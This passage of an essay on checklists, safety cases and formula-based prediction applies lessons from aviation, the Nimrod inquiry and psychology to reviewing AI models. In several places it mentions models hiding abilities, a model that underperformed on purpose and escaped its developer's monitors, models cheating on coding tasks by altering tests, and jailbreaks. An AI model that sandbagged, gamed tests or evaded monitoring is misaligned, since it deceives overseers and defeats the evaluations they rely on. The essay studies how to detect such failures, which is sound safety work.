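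The software for calculating the landing distance added a safety margin for each failed system. When the crew entered nine failures, the required distance exceeded the length of the runway and the software gave no result. They tried again with the aircraft's actual weight and got an answer that left 100 metres to spare. They also tested the controls by hand before the approach, and again as they prepared the aircraft for landing. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

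One engine then would not shut down. The crew tried the normal switch, the fire button and the extinguishers. The airport's fire service had no procedure for this, but firefighters eventually stopped the engine with foam.

Five pilots were in the cockpit, more than usual, which helped the crew gather information. The ATSB thought the captain and first officer alone would probably have responded similarly, though perhaps more slowly.

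Both crews relied heavily on written procedures, and both could tell when a step no longer suited their aircraft. A non-expert would struggle to make that judgment. They could read out an instruction to fly at 300 knots, but if they didn't know why the speed mattered, they couldn't judge what to do when the aircraft couldn't reach it.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI models?

Cockpit checklists depend partly on aircraft staying much the same. American regulators approved the A320 in 1988, and crews were still flying that type in 2009. Frequent checklist revisions can cause problems. Degani and Wiener describe an airline that changed the checklist for a new aircraft seven times between January and May 1987, and accident investigators thought the changes might have confused its crews.

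AI developers release new models every few months, and the tests they use go out of date. Anthropic already plans to drop the DNA test it used on Mythos 5.1. A checklist that named particular tests would need constant revision, and its users might stop taking it seriously. Questions about how the developer carried out the review, such as which version it tested, should stay useful for longer.

Pilots can also look up the right flap setting for a given weight and runway. Reviewers of AI systems have no such table for how many transcripts are enough to rule out hidden abilities, but it still helps to record the details, as pilots do when they announce a setting. If an entry reads "800 transcripts, none from tests on novel weapons" instead of "audit completed", an expert has something specific to question.

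Feedback may be the biggest difference. A pilot who forgets the flaps on approach will probably notice, because the aircraft handles differently. Degani and Wiener searched reports from 1983 to 1989 and found none of crews landing without flaps. An aircraft taxis normally without them, and the Northwest and Delta crews didn't discover the mistake until they tried to take off. A model that hides an ability could likewise seem normal throughout testing and might not fail visibly until long after release. Automatic monitoring might catch it, but the takeoff warnings failed in both crashes, and so did OpenAI's monitors when GPT-6 Astra underperformed on purpose.

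Training looks like the easiest condition to meet. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and AI reviewers could practise on safety reports with deliberate omissions or on models trained to hide an ability. But training won't make people careful on every routine case, since the crews who skipped their checklists were trained professionals.

Aviation also revises its procedures after accidents, but not always quickly or well. After a Pan American crew took off without flaps and crashed in 1968, investigators asked for a review of airlines' checklists, and the same mistake destroyed the Northwest aircraft almost 19 years later. Revisions can also introduce gaps. In 2005, Airbus moved the steps for landing on water into the A320's engine-failure list so that crews wouldn't have to switch between procedures. The NTSB noted that the combined list was long and lacked a step for silencing unnecessary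 ground warnings.

AI companies could learn from mistakes before a disaster happens by copying NASA's voluntary reporting system, in which pilots describe mistakes that did not end in a crash. We know about the Denver crew's fuel mistake from such a report. An AI equivalent could collect cases in which a safety test missed a problem that someone found later. It would help less with hidden abilities, because a developer can report a missed problem only after someone discovers it.

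## When does required safety paperwork displace the thinking it should record?

Pilots can answer a checklist correctly without looking at the controls. An organisation that has to document that something is safe can make the same mistake over several years. The clearest example is the safety case for a British military aircraft that caught fire about 18 months after the people responsible for it finished the document.

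### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, fire broke out aboard the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 during a mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. The fire was in the lower fuselage, where the crew could not reach it, and all 14 people on board died. Britain had not lost so many service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War. The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and published the result as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

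According to the executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, collected in a compartment next to a fuel tank and ignited on a hot-air duct. Designers had created the danger in three steps, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Quite possibly, no part of the aircraft failed that day. Somebody had to think about the design to find the danger, because a mechanic looking for something broken might have found nothing.

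A safety case is supposed to make people do that, and Britain made them compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had designed the Nimrod, did the first two phases of the work. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

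BAE handed over its part of the work in 2004 with 40% of the hazards still "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, was both. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then reviewed the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted responsibility for the company's failings and apologised.

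Somebody who knew the aircraft could have corrected many of the errors. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, describes several of them.

| What the safety case's writers claimed | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the compartment | The compartment had no such system |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight |
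| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | Some parts had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and, on operational aircraft, about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, knew how they used the duct. But Haddon-Cave said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that they had no part in drawing up the safety case and that very few of them knew it existed. Full access to it was available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

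Haddon-Cave thought this happened mainly because everyone involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years. They saw the safety case as a way to document what they already knew, so an open hazard looked like unfinished paperwork. They did not reconsider even when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the project team was still working on the safety case.

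Thirty years of flying was evidence that the aircraft was safe. But much of that record came from before the aircraft had its permanent refuelling equipment, in about 1989, or from the less demanding missions it flew before the RAF started using the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s. A good safety case would have established which of those 30 years were still relevant.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. That may be right, but he knew which hazard had killed the crew, whereas BAE's staff had to pick it out of a long list. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence, including a target to reduce costs by 20% in five years. Overstretched people who already thought the aircraft was safe might have done a poor job of any review, even without a long document to write.

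Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but have the military write its own instead of paying industry to do it, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise document for its whole life, backed by one list of risks. He also wanted to call it a "Risk Case", so that its writers would look for ways the aircraft might be dangerous instead of assembling proof that it wasn't. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), but its later manual still uses the term "safety case".

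### Why do people write documents that change nothing?

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, offers the broadest explanation. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) argues that political demands for accountability led organisations to make more of their work formal and auditable, whether or not audits could deliver the assurance people expected. Audits also impose their own values, which can harm the organisation under audit. An auditor can easily confirm that every hazard has a signed entry, but only someone who understands fuel systems can judge whether the proposed fix would work, so staff who want to pass the audit will put their effort into the entries.

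Haddon-Cave found the same complaint in the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, the safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan (2019) use "safety work" for activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, and "the safety of work" for the actual prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, which may or may not also prevent injuries. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a hostile commentary on the idea, lists the four kinds of safety work in their model. People affirm that they value safety, prove to outsiders that work is safe, set and follow rules, or physically change the workplace. The Nimrod safety case was largely an effort to prove safety to others, whereas fitting a fire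 suppression system in the compartment would have been a physical change.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, add that a safety document can be useful to an organisation without affecting safety. For example, if a contract requires a safety plan before work can begin, the plan's immediate use is to let the work begin. If staff at an AI company couldn't release a model until its system card was ready, they would have a similar incentive to finish the card, and a finding that reopened a question would delay them.

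These explanations fit the Nimrod story well, but none rests on much measurement. Power's book is an argument about institutions. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers critics of the thesis with a newer model, also theoretical, in which keeping an audit trail shapes people's habits so that they go on producing one. Rae and Provan present a model, and Hutchinson and colleagues describe their paper as theoretical.

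The closest thing to data is an observational study of safety professionals, *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019). The professionals concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety and social activities, and had difficulty getting physical changes made within their organisations. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. These findings support the claim that much safety work has no clear link to preventing injuries, but they don't show whether companies with less paperwork have fewer accidents.

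Case studies like that of the Nimrod also overrepresent bad safety cases, because investigators read a safety case most closely after a disaster. If another safety case prevented a fire by leading an engineer to move a pipe, no public inquiry would have recorded it.

### A checklist that nobody checked

There is firmer evidence about a simpler kind of required form. Papers on animal experiments often leave out details that readers need to judge the results, such as whether the researchers assigned the animals to groups at random. In 2010, an expert group published the ARRIVE guidelines, which list what these papers should report. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested whether asking authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist led them to report more of the recommended details.

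The IICARus trial covered 1,689 papers submitted to the journal PLOS ONE between March and June 2015. For a random half, the journal told authors that they had to complete the checklist before review could proceed, and to give the page where the paper dealt with each item. The authors didn't know they were part of a study. The journal still let a paper through if its authors ignored a second request. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers.

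Trained assessors then scored the 672 papers that the journal accepted, without knowing which authors had received the request. No paper met all 38 parts of the guidelines. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant parts if the journal had asked for a checklist and 36.8% if it hadn't. Only the part on how the animals were kept, such as their food, water and lighting, improved significantly. The share of papers that described this properly was 74.1% with the request and 52.1% without it.

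Details such as the temperature of the animal room are probably the easiest to fix late, because an author can look them up after the experiment. By then, it is too late to keep the person measuring the results from knowing which animals were treated. The share of papers that reported this blinding barely moved, from 18.8% to 19.2%. More papers mentioned whether animals were assigned at random (41.5% compared with 29.1%), but Hair and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain that difference. The request also increased the median time papers spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

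Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 came with a completed form. The trial can't show whether the form made authors think less about their experiments, because it measured only what they reported. It does show that most authors could complete the form and leave their papers much as they were. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* suggests how this can happen. It examined 250 animal studies from 2018 and found three with a reporting checklist attached, and the answers on those checklists did not always match the papers. Three is too few to estimate how common such mismatches are.

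Ten Nature journals had better results with a different checklist. Authors had to complete it at the first revision, with a lot of involvement from editors, and reporting improved more than at comparable journals. Those studies looked back at papers from before and after the change, so other causes are possible. But Hair and colleagues also cite a randomised trial at a medical journal in which checking papers against reporting guidelines during peer review improved the papers. A reporting checklist seems to work better when someone reads the answers.

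Readers may still need expertise to check whether a paper reports what a checklist requires. In IICARus, two assessors scored each paper independently. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the title named the species, but no more often than chance would predict on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for a statistical test (for instance, the single animal or the whole cage). Both are yes-or-no questions about what is on the page, but the second requires the assessor to understand the statistics.

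### A law that leaves its scope to employers

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when, unlike with PLOS ONE's form, it is unclear who must comply. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain software to hire or promote have had to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor calculates how often the software favours people of each sex and ethnic group, and the employer must publish the results and notify applicants.

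In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as if they were applying for jobs. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The study can't show that the roughly 95% of employers that published no audit were breaking the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. One employer might therefore need an audit while another using identical software does not, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer that has published nothing may not use such software, may have decided that its software is exempt, or may have done the audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption.

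Employers with bad audit results have good reason not to publish them. As a rule of thumb, American regulators often look for a group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above that line. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse ratios may have chosen not to publish. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could comply by publishing a very low one, but doing so might invite a discrimination claim that costs far more than the fine for not publishing.

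The city's enforcement relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints. When state auditors later checked the city's work, they found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Even a short and fairly clear form needs someone with the power to ask why it is missing, and so do the safety documents that laws require from AI developers.

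### What would happen without the forms?

Defenders of safety cases usually point to Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. Explosions and fire destroyed it on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the disaster probably began when the night shift started a pump whose safety valve the day shift had removed. Someone had recorded the removal, but the night shift did not know about it.

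Cullen recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and Britain made this law in 1992. Until then, operators had mainly followed detailed government rules. A company can follow every rule and still miss a danger that the rule-writers never considered, so Cullen wanted operators to find the hazards on their own platforms and explain how they controlled them. It is hard to say how much the safety cases helped, because Britain also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator at about the same time.

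Cullen also led the later Ladbroke Grove inquiry. By then he recognized that safety cases tended to become bureaucratic, and Haddon-Cave quotes him saying so. Cullen proposed removing detail from the document and referring readers to where they could find it. Despite what he had read about the Nimrod, Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

A written argument also gives other people something to challenge. According to the UK government's manual, reviewers can return to the argument, work out what follows if some of the evidence is weak, and check whether it still holds when an aircraft takes on a new kind of mission. METR could object to Anthropic's survey on automated research only because Anthropic had described the survey in its risk report, rather than simply announcing that its experts were satisfied.

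Even the Nimrod documents contained a useful warning. BAE had recorded H73 as open, so anyone at QinetiQ or on the project team who read the reports could have asked why. The documents also let the review establish who had signed what. If the same people had only agreed in a meeting that the aircraft was safe, they would have left much less to question.

Abolishing the safety case would not have made the people who prepared it more curious. They believed the Nimrod was safe before they began the paperwork, and they would probably have gone on believing so without it. The strongest counterargument is that a bad safety case was worse than none in one respect, because it gave false reassurance. A reader wrongly told that the compartment had a fire suppression system would have had less reason to worry about a fire there.

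### Signs that a document has become a formality

A reviewer can't see whether people thought hard while writing a document, but can look at what happened to it and what resulted from it. The table lists signs that are fairly easy to check, each with an innocent explanation, because no sign proves much by itself.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No decision changed | Ask which design, test, limit or date changed because of a finding | The team fixed problems before writing them up |
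| No item ever failed | Count the failures across all past cases | Teams withdraw weak cases before the review |
| Text copied between versions | Compare the versions, then check the copied parts against the new system | The facts are the same |
| Items still open at sign-off | Count them and ask who accepted each one | Someone with authority knowingly accepted the risk |
| Hardly anyone opens it | Look at the access records | People work from a good summary |
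| The people doing the work don't know it | Ask them to describe it | It covers something they don't handle |

The most informative sign is probably that the paperwork changed no decisions, and knowing when it was written helps to interpret that. Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher whose work the UK government's manual summarises, warns about "apologetic" safety cases. Engineers write these after finishing the design, when changing it would cost too much, so they make the best argument they can from whatever evidence exists. Outsiders will find this hard to check for AI models, because published system cards usually don't show whether an earlier draft changed anything.

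When nobody ever fails a checklist item, everyone may be doing the task well, or people may be ticking the box without doing it, as one critic suspected of Ontario's hospitals. An organisation can find out which by sending someone to watch, as the researchers in Colorado did.

Copied text needs the most care, because developers may reuse text that was true of the last model without checking it against the new one. They should still describe an unchanged test in the same words each time, since rewording it would make the versions harder to compare. Kelly also suggests being suspicious when all the safety cases in a field start to look alike, because the writers may be forcing their problems into a structure that a regulator accepted before.

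Access records are easy to collect and can show how little some documents are used. A contributor to the safety magazine HindSight (2017) found that 28% of one organisation's 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines were out of date, and that nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, including by their own authors. The contributor thought staff often wrote such documents for outside agencies, so that the organisation could point to a policy after an incident.

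The most direct test is to pick a few claims and check them against the system itself. A reviewer who visited one Nimrod would have seen that the compartment had no fire suppression system. A reviewer of an AI model could ask for the transcripts behind a claim and read some of them, though usually only the developer can provide them.

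## When do fixed rules judge better than experts?

Surgical checklists and safety cases leave the final judgment to a person, but a formula produces the judgment and so can replace the expert. Psychologists have compared formulas with experts for almost a century, mainly on predictions of how people will behave or recover, and the experts have rarely been more accurate.

In one of the first tests, published in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, crime and earlier offences, and counted how many pointed towards success or failure on parole. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the count was right 76% of the time when it predicted success, slightly worse than two prison psychiatrists, who were right 85% and 80% of the time. When it predicted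 failure, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had also set some cases aside as doubtful, while the count covered everyone.

### Meehl's comparison

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected such studies in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He contrasted clinical prediction, in which people think about the evidence and perhaps discuss it, with statistical prediction, which uses a formula. Meehl was comparing ways of combining evidence rather than kinds of evidence, since both methods can use test scores or a psychiatrist's impression of a patient.

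Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria were. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. He was cautious about what this proved, because nearly all the studies involved predicting success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from severe mental illness, and some gave little information about how skilled the clinicians were.

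Many more comparisons followed, and Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 of them in a meta-analysis published in 2000. On average, mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than clinicians' predictions. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the mechanical predictions did better in 63 of the studies, the two methods were about equal in 65, and the clinicians did better in 8.

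*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes an earlier analysis of the same studies. In that analysis, a difference in accuracy counted as a win only if it was about as large as the difference between 60% and 50% correct. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, and in none did the formula use more information than the clinicians had. More experienced or better trained clinicians did no better against the formulas, and the eight studies that clinicians won had nothing obvious in common.

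When a formula and experts judge equally well, the formula is still the better choice if it costs less. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. If the same were true of AI safety reviews, companies could give much of their scarce specialists' work to people with less training, and outsiders could repeat the calculation.

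The meta-analysis may understate what experts offer. To keep the comparison fair, Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to make a prediction and the formula could not. But for someone reviewing an AI system, the most useful answer may be that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

### Adding up the inputs

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that the advantage of formulas over experts depends much less on the exact weight given to each input than one might assume.

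One of Dawes's examples came from his own psychology department at the University of Oregon. An admissions committee rated applicants, and several years later the faculty rated those who had enrolled. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. A formula using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.38 with the faculty's ratings when its weights were fitted to past students, and 0.48 when Dawes weighted the three inputs equally. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so it is uncertain, but other studies showed a similar pattern.

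| What people predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights did better than the average judge, as long as each input counted in the right direction. Fitted weights clearly beat equal ones only for the psychiatric diagnoses, where there were 861 patients and 11 inputs. For the students' grades, there were 90 students and 10 inputs. Dawes suggests that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 past cases per input to beat equal ones, because in a small sample they partly reflect chance.

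To use equal weights, one first has to put the inputs on a common scale. For each input, subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely past cases spread around the average:

*z* = (value − average) ÷ standard deviation

score = *z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃

If a higher value of some input makes the outcome less likely, its sign has to be reversed before adding.

Suppose a reviewer wants to predict which of three AI models will cheat most often on coding tasks after release, for example by altering a test instead of fixing the program. For each model, the reviewer has the cheating rate in the developer's tests, an expert's rating of how readily the model bends rules in a sample of transcripts, and the rate of complaints from early users. The numbers here are invented. Among earlier models, the cheating rate averaged 4% (standard deviation 2 percentage points),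 the expert's rating averaged 5 out of 10 (standard deviation 1), and complaints averaged 30 per 10,000 tasks (standard deviation 10).

| Model | Cheating rate | Expert's rating | Complaints | Standardised values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 4 | 50 | 0, −1, +2 | +1 |
| B | 7% | 6.5 | 30 | +1.5, +1.5, 0 | +3 |
| C | 3% | 5 | 20 | −0.5, 0, −1 | −1.5 |

The formula puts B first, though a reader might have worried more about A, which has by far the most complaints. Adding the raw numbers would also put A first, because complaints come in tens and the ratings in single digits. B stays first unless complaints count for more than twice as much as each of the other inputs, so the reviewers don't need to agree on exact weights.

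The score ranks the models, but it doesn't show how likely B is to cheat or whether B is fit for release. Dawes defended rankings by arguing that most social decisions involve choosing the best of several options, such as applicants. A company deciding whether to release one model also needs a cut-off, which the formula can't provide.

### Why the sum does better

A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs, whereas people often judge the same case differently on another day and disagree with each other. In one of the studies Meehl discussed, three skilled judges read notes from first interviews and predicted which clients would make progress. Their predictions disagreed and were no better than chance. The same judges also rated more specific factors from the notes, and a crude formula that combined those ratings did predict progress.

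To separate judges' opinions from their inconsistency, Lewis Goldberg (1970) had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality-test profiles, then built a formula for each clinician that copied the weight the clinician seemed to give each part of the test. The formula applied those weights the same way every time, and for 26 of the 29 it was more accurate than the clinician. The gain was fairly small, with the average correlation rising from 0.28 to 0.31. Weighting every part of the test equally did better still, so the clinicians' opinions about what mattered most weren't adding much.

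Experts are much better at deciding what to look for and recording what they find than at combining those findings into an overall judgment. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then usually fatal. The doctors scored several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula that a clerk could calculate from their feature scores did.

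A dispute over police bullets in Denver in the 1970s shows how this division of labour can work in a public decision. The police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties groups said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts to support them. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers which effects mattered. The policymakers named three: stopping an attacker, seriously injuring the person shot, and harming bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each effect, but were not asked which bullet the city should buy. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three effects equally. This led them to a bullet that stopped people better than the one in use and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it.

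AI reviews often mix up the same two questions. A biologist can say how much a model would help with a laboratory procedure, but has no special authority on how much extra risk the public should accept.

### What a formula needs, and the broken leg

Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for building and using a formula. People need a reliable way to measure the outcome, a body of similar past cases, and confidence that they have the right inputs. The formula must be worth its cost, and conditions must not change so fast that it becomes obsolete.

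Equal weights relax some of this because, as Dawes points out, one can add up sensible inputs even when nobody can measure the outcome, as long as it is known whether a higher value on each input suggests a better or worse outcome. But then nobody can check whether the score works. Researchers could calculate the four rows of correlations above only because they eventually learned each student's grades and each patient's diagnosis.

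Meehl himself gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the prediction, because the injury will keep him home and broken legs are too rare to be among the equation's inputs.

Experts like the broken-leg example, but they tend to find too many such exceptions. In another study that Meehl reviewed, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new college students after interviewing them. Counsellors who adjusted the formula's prediction tended to make it worse, although the result was only borderline significant. The counsellors who were poor at predicting did as well as the good ones once they could use the formula's table.

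A real broken leg is a definite fact with an obvious effect. If half the runs in a dangerous-skills test crashed before the model could answer, a low score means very little, and a reviewer should overrule any formula that treats it as reassuring. A general feeling that this model differs from the last one is a much weaker reason to overrule the formula. A company could test how well its staff distinguish the two by recording the formula's answer before anyone overrules it, along with the reason for overruling it, and checking later whether the formula or the reviewer was right.

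### When can intuition be trusted?

Kahneman spent his career documenting errors in expert judgment, and Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree, but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain reliable signs of what is happening or will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

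Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it, though they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a set of signs of infection, some not yet in the medical literature. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts don't meet the first condition, because they have hardly any reliable signs to use.

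Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who was proud of predicting which patients would get typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was probably giving them the disease.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he knew how each would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as certain about the next candidate.

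Experts may also be skilled at only part of their job. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, a virologist may see at once that a model's laboratory plan would fail, but have no special skill at judging whether the model makes an attack more likely.

Formulas have an advantage over experts when the signs are weak, because people miss them or use them inconsistently, and a formula gets a little more out of them. Formulas also do better when the signs are almost perfect, since a person would usually be right but will occasionally stop paying attention. Checking that the tested and released versions of a model match is a task of this second kind, and software could probably do it more reliably than a tired reviewer.

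### Scoring the parts before the whole

Psychiatrists and psychologists use structured professional judgment, a compromise between fixed rules and expert judgment, to assess whether someone is likely to be violent. Its best-known form is the HCR-20. An assessor rates 20 risk factors about the person's history, current mental state and future circumstances, and then judges the overall risk as low, moderate or high. The assessor doesn't have to follow the total score, which would decide the category in an actuarial tool.

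*Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* tested this on 100 patients who had been found not guilty because of a mental disorder and later released. Assessors agreed reasonably well on the final category (0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their final judgments predicted violence after release and improved on predictions from the numerical score alone.

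Chevalier (2017) pooled research on tools of this kind and found that total scores and final judgments usually predicted about equally well, differing significantly in only 8 of 69 samples. But even after controlling for the total score, higher final ratings went with roughly twice the odds of the predicted behaviour. The assessors did better than the college counsellors who adjusted a formula's prediction, perhaps because the assessors had to rate each risk factor first.

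The evidence is weaker on whether any of this prevents violence. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* reviewed the research and found only one study designed to test whether using the tool changed how much violence occurred. Most studies had tested it as if it were an actuarial tool. Studies of the latest version had not examined the steps in which assessors imagine how violence might happen and plan to prevent it. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, also note uncertainty about the quality of the evidence that such tools predict violence in specialist mental health settings.

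Prevention also makes predictions harder to score. If an assessor correctly judges that a patient is dangerous and the hospital prevents the violence, the assessor looks wrong. An AI safety reviewer whose warning leads a company to fix a model would have the same problem.

Businesses have a similar procedure, the mediating assessments protocol. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony proposed it in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* for choices such as whether to buy another company, and Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein later included it in their book *Noise*. The people running the decision list the important aspects in advance and have each one assessed separately, on the facts. Nobody gives an overall view until all the assessments are in, and then the decision-makers can use their intuition. Kahneman told The Washington Post, as quoted in the NZ Herald, that one essential purpose is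 "basically to delay intuition".

Separating the assessments helps prevent a strong first impression from biasing later ones. For example, a reviewer who has just read that a model did badly at planning a biological attack may more readily accept a weak audit for hidden abilities.

Support for the protocol comes mainly from research on hiring, including Kahneman's work in the army. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he describes redesigning the interview for combat recruits so that interviewers scored six traits one at a time. The sum of these scores predicted performance much better than the old interviewers' overall impressions had. Kahneman also let the new interviewers close their eyes at the end and give an overall rating, which predicted performance about as well as the sum. These results are encouraging, but the army could compare thousands of recruits' scores with how they later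 performed. A company that makes one big acquisition, or releases one unusually capable model, learns much less about whether the procedure helped.

### Which parts of an AI review suit a formula?

Nobody has a large enough set of AI catastrophes to fit a formula to. But smaller failures are common, and people can count them. Examples include jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, and models cheating on tests. The table sorts some of a reviewer's questions by whether anyone can find out the answers for past cases.

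| Question | Past cases with known answers | What suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the safeguards stop known kinds of jailbreak? | Large numbers of attempts that worked or failed | A formula |
| How often will the model cheat on coding tasks? | Runs that someone has checked | A formula, once experts have defined cheating |
| Which transcripts should a person read first? | Readers' verdicts on earlier transcripts | A formula to rank them, then a person to read them |
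| Will a known type of incident happen again? | Incident reports, if people keep reporting them in the same way | A formula, with regular checks |
| Is the model hiding abilities? | Only models that researchers have told or trained to hide them | Experts, with a formula's result as one piece of evidence |
| Could the model help cause a catastrophe? | None | Experts |

Even the first few questions are harder than predicting students' grades. A developer may have thousands of jailbreak attempts on one model, but those attempts are little help in judging the next model if its safeguards work differently. When reviewers predict from one model to another, each model counts as a single case. By Dawes's rule of thumb, they would need 45 to 60 models to fit weights to just three inputs, so they would usually do better with equal weights.

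Students and parolees also couldn't do much to change the facts in their files. A developer can train a model until it scores well on the formula's inputs, and people who write jailbreaks will look for methods the formula doesn't cover. Reviewers would have to keep comparing the formula's predictions with what happened after release, and replace inputs that no longer helped predict it.

Adding up scores fails more seriously when one answer changes the meaning of the others. Dawes's method assumes that each input points the same way regardless of the other inputs. Good grades, for example, are a good sign whether or not an applicant has strong references. But a low score on a weapons test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. If Mythos 5.1 had been hiding its abilities and the sandbagging audit had caught it, adding that bad result to good results on ten capability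 tests would have produced a rating of fairly safe, when the bad result should have made reviewers doubt the other ten.

A more complicated formula could include that dependence, but only if someone had noticed it first. People using the mediating assessments protocol assess each part separately, so they would leave the problem for the final discussion.

Researchers could study how to detect hidden abilities by creating cases where the answer is known. They could train some models to underperform, leave others alone, and test whether a formula or a panel of experts is better at telling them apart. This would give the experts the feedback they now lack. But a model that learned to underperform without anyone intending it might behave differently from the ones trained to do so, so a good result would give the method only limited support.

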